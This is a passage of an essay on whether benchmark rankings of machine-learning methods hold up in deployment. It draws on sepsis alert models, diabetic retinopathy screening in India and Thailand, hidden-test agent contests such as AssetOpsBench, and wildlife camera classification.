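AUROC also doesn't show which alert threshold a hospital should use or how many alerts staff would have to review. Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to find 60% of sepsis cases and would miss far more patients if it used Emory's threshold of 37. Even with a suitable threshold for each site, staff would have to review 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

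The last column of the table matters too. On Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because those scores are unreliable. It therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of sepsis cases, so a model that finds 60% of the remaining cases finds about 42% of all cases. The share removed depends partly on how quickly a hospital can draw and process blood, which benchmarks of patient records don't usually measure.

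### Which sepsis model did better in use

The sepsis study also compared two models on the same live patients, which makes it the closest of these studies to a test of ranking transfer. When the second version took over the alerts, the first continued to score patients in the background. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and the second version's was higher at all four.

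The result agrees with TableShift and TabReD, where boosted trees ranked near the top. But it can't show that the benchmarks predicted the order correctly, because when Epic changed the type of model, it also added local fine-tuning and handled some earlier problems differently. Wong and colleagues could not test the second version without the fine-tuning. Two models also have only two possible orders, so agreement by chance is likely.

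The comparison may favor the model that controlled the alerts. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders and so create the label that makes the alert look correct.

Suppose, for example, that 100 patients have sepsis, and that each of two models would flag 60 of them, independently of the other. Only the first model sends alerts. Doctors order the necessary tests and treatment for 57 of the 60 patients it flags, but for only 30 of the other 40. The study therefore records 87 cases. The live model appears to find

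57 / 87 = 65.5%

of them, while the silent model, which flags 60% of both groups, appears to find

(0.6 × 57 + 0.6 × 30) / 87 = 60%.

The live model seems better although the two are equally good.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge the risk of such bias but point out that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, and that all four systems had already used alerts from the old one. This makes a large bias less likely but does not rule it out, because replacing one source of alerts with another could change which patients received a diagnosis without changing the total. Such an effect would have to be substantial to explain the second version's whole lead.

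### Retinal screening and unusable photos

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Screening programs photograph the back of the eye and refer patients whose photos show serious disease. Automated grading is attractive where eye specialists are scarce.

Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, compared a Google system's grades with expert grades for a random sample of 4,537 patients, drawn from more than 600,000 whose photos the system had graded. The system detected 97.0% of cases of severe or worse disease and correctly ruled it out in 96.4% of the other patients. It graded the severe cases it missed as moderate disease rather than as healthy, so the researchers put the rate of clinically important misses at zero. A benchmark that scored only exact grades would have counted all of these cases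 as errors.

The result was much worse in a study that took screening out of the hospital. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a commercial system trained on photos that experts took with fixed cameras, after using drops to widen the patients' pupils. In the study, field workers with little training went from house to house in 20 regions of India and photographed 20,489 eyes with handheld cameras, without using the drops.

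The system flagged 62.7% of the eyes that needed a referral, and only 29.6% of the eyes it flagged needed one. House-to-house visits reach many healthy people, which lowers the second percentage for any detector, so the study doesn't show how much of the poor performance was due to the cameras and how much to the patients.

Photo quality was a problem, because the published figures imply that about 16% of the eyes had no photo good enough to grade. The system flagged only 65% of these eyes as ungradable and graded the rest. It also rejected about 9% of the eyes that had a usable photo.

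Many test sets leave this problem out. For instance, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* evaluated a system on 25,326 photos from Thailand's national screening program, all of them gradable. The system found 97% of the cases that needed a referral, compared with 74% for the program's human graders, with only slightly more false alarms.

How much the unusable photos matter depends on what the clinic does with them. Suppose a system finds 97% of cases on usable photos, 16% of patients have no usable photo, and disease is equally common in both groups. If those patients go home without a referral, the program finds

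0.84 × 97 = 81%

of all cases. If it refers every one of them, it finds about 97%, but eye clinics must also see many more healthy people. The system and its benchmark score are the same under both policies.

A shift benchmark could have revealed part of this in advance by holding out images from handheld cameras and keeping the bad photos. Holding out images from another hospital with the same kind of camera probably would not have been enough. Neither test would measure whether a field worker has time to take a second photo, or whether a referred patient can travel to a clinic.

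### Hidden tests for language-model agents

Researchers who study language-model agents, which use software tools to plan and carry out tasks, have started to discuss ranking transfer explicitly. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) call it predictive validity, the correlation between systems' rankings on a leaderboard's cases and their rankings on new ones. They cite Bandel and colleagues' analysis of six agent benchmarks, in which rank correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

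Patel, El Maghraoui and their team propose three tests of increasing difficulty. The first uses new scenarios of the same kinds as before, the second holds out a whole kind of equipment, and the third rewords requests without changing their meaning. They would accept that their concern about leaderboards is mistaken if the rank correlation is at least 0.85 on two of the three tests.

They also propose to rank each agent c by

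PV(c) = α × mean score - β × variation in rank under shift - γ × spread of scores across scenarios.

The weights α, β and γ would come from data, but the team has not yet estimated them. Depending on their values, an agent could rise in this ranking by being consistently mediocre.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* is a position paper with no new controlled experiments. It draws mainly on fourteen studies that extend one benchmark for industrial agents and on seven earlier papers. For direct evidence that rankings change, it cites a contest that Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) analyzed in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*. Teams built agents for industrial maintenance tasks such as diagnosing faults in cooling equipment. In one track they could change how an agent planned its work, and in the other how it carried out a plan. Every team used the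 same language model.

Each agent faced 11 public scenarios, followed by 11 hidden ones about other kinds of equipment:

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Average hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Rank correlation | 0.69 | -0.13 |

On the planning track, scores fell by 11.3 points but the ranking partly held. On the execution track, the average score hardly changed but the public ranking did not predict the hidden one. The size of the drop therefore did not indicate whether the ranking would hold.

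The execution result is weak evidence because the test had only 11 scenarios, each worth 9.1 points. The public leader fell from 72.73 to 45.45 by succeeding in three fewer scenarios, and two teams rose from 45.45 to 63.64 by succeeding in two more each. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* gives a 95% interval of about -0.64 to 0.45 for the rank correlation, which is wide but excludes a strong positive relationship.

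The organizers also ran each team's best public submission on the hidden test. If a team made several similar submissions, the highest-scoring one was probably somewhat lucky, and its score would tend to fall on new scenarios even without a shift. This could explain part of the drop on the planning track.

A scoring mistake made the final ranking even less certain. One part of the score should have counted for 10% of the total, but the organizers left it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100. Correcting the scale would have swapped first and second place. Patel, Shyalika and their team tried 80 combinations of weights and scales, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

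Another study of agents, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), used selections of tasks from eight benchmarks to predict results on the full benchmarks. Predictions of the agents' order stayed accurate across the evaluation methods, while predictions of their scores became much worse. This supports testing agents on fewer tasks. It doesn't show that their order will be the same in deployment, because the selected tasks and the predicted results came from the same benchmarks.

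Domain generalization contests also use hidden data. In the NICO challenge, the organizers reran leading entries on private photos. *SimpleDG* (2022), which describes one of these entries, reports that the entry kept its rank on one track and improved it on the other, while other entries changed places. A team's account of its own success is not neutral evidence, but like the other contest, it shows that public rankings can change on hidden data.

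A hidden test is closer to deployment than a public one because teams can't tune their systems to it. But the organizers still choose the cases, and the test involves no customers, working machines or consequences. The position paper's claim that aggregate scores do not predict what an operator would see in deployment is too strong, since no operator took part in the contest. Elsewhere the paper acknowledges that it has no data linking rankings to outcomes such as false alarms, avoided incidents, or how often staff override an agent.

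### Why field reports rarely rank methods

A company normally deploys only the model that did best in its own tests, so a later report can show how well that model worked but not whether another would have done better. Even a large drop in performance after deployment doesn't mean the company chose the wrong method, because the alternatives might all have dropped further.

Getting labels is another obstacle. Brant and colleagues had expert grades for less than 1% of the patients that the retinal system had screened. Their random sample was large enough to check one good system, but comparing several methods that differ by half a point would take many more labels. In other fields the labels arrive late. By the time a lender knows which borrowers have defaulted, it may have replaced the model, and economic conditions may have changed.

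A live system can also change the outcome it predicts. A sepsis alert may lead to treatment that prevents organ damage, making the alert look like a false alarm. This would make the model look less accurate, whereas the extra tests and treatment orders in the earlier example would make it look more accurate. Researchers can't assume that the two effects cancel out. Neither Wong and colleagues' study nor the evaluation of the retinal system in India establishes whether patients' health improved.

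Silent scoring solves some of these problems. A hospital can let one model send alerts while several others score the same patients in the background, as the first version of the Epic model did. If the hospital had already ranked all the models on a shift benchmark, it could compare that ranking with how the models rank on its own patients. Experts could review a random sample of patients, including some whom no model had flagged, to reduce the live model's advantage.

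Such a test would be easier to run with wildlife cameras. A conservation project could train several models using the methods compared on iWildCam, install cameras at new sites, and save every photo. All the models could classify the same photos, because their predictions wouldn't affect which animals appeared. Ecologists would need to label only a random sample, plus extra photos of rare species, to see whether the methods ranked in the same order as on the benchmark.
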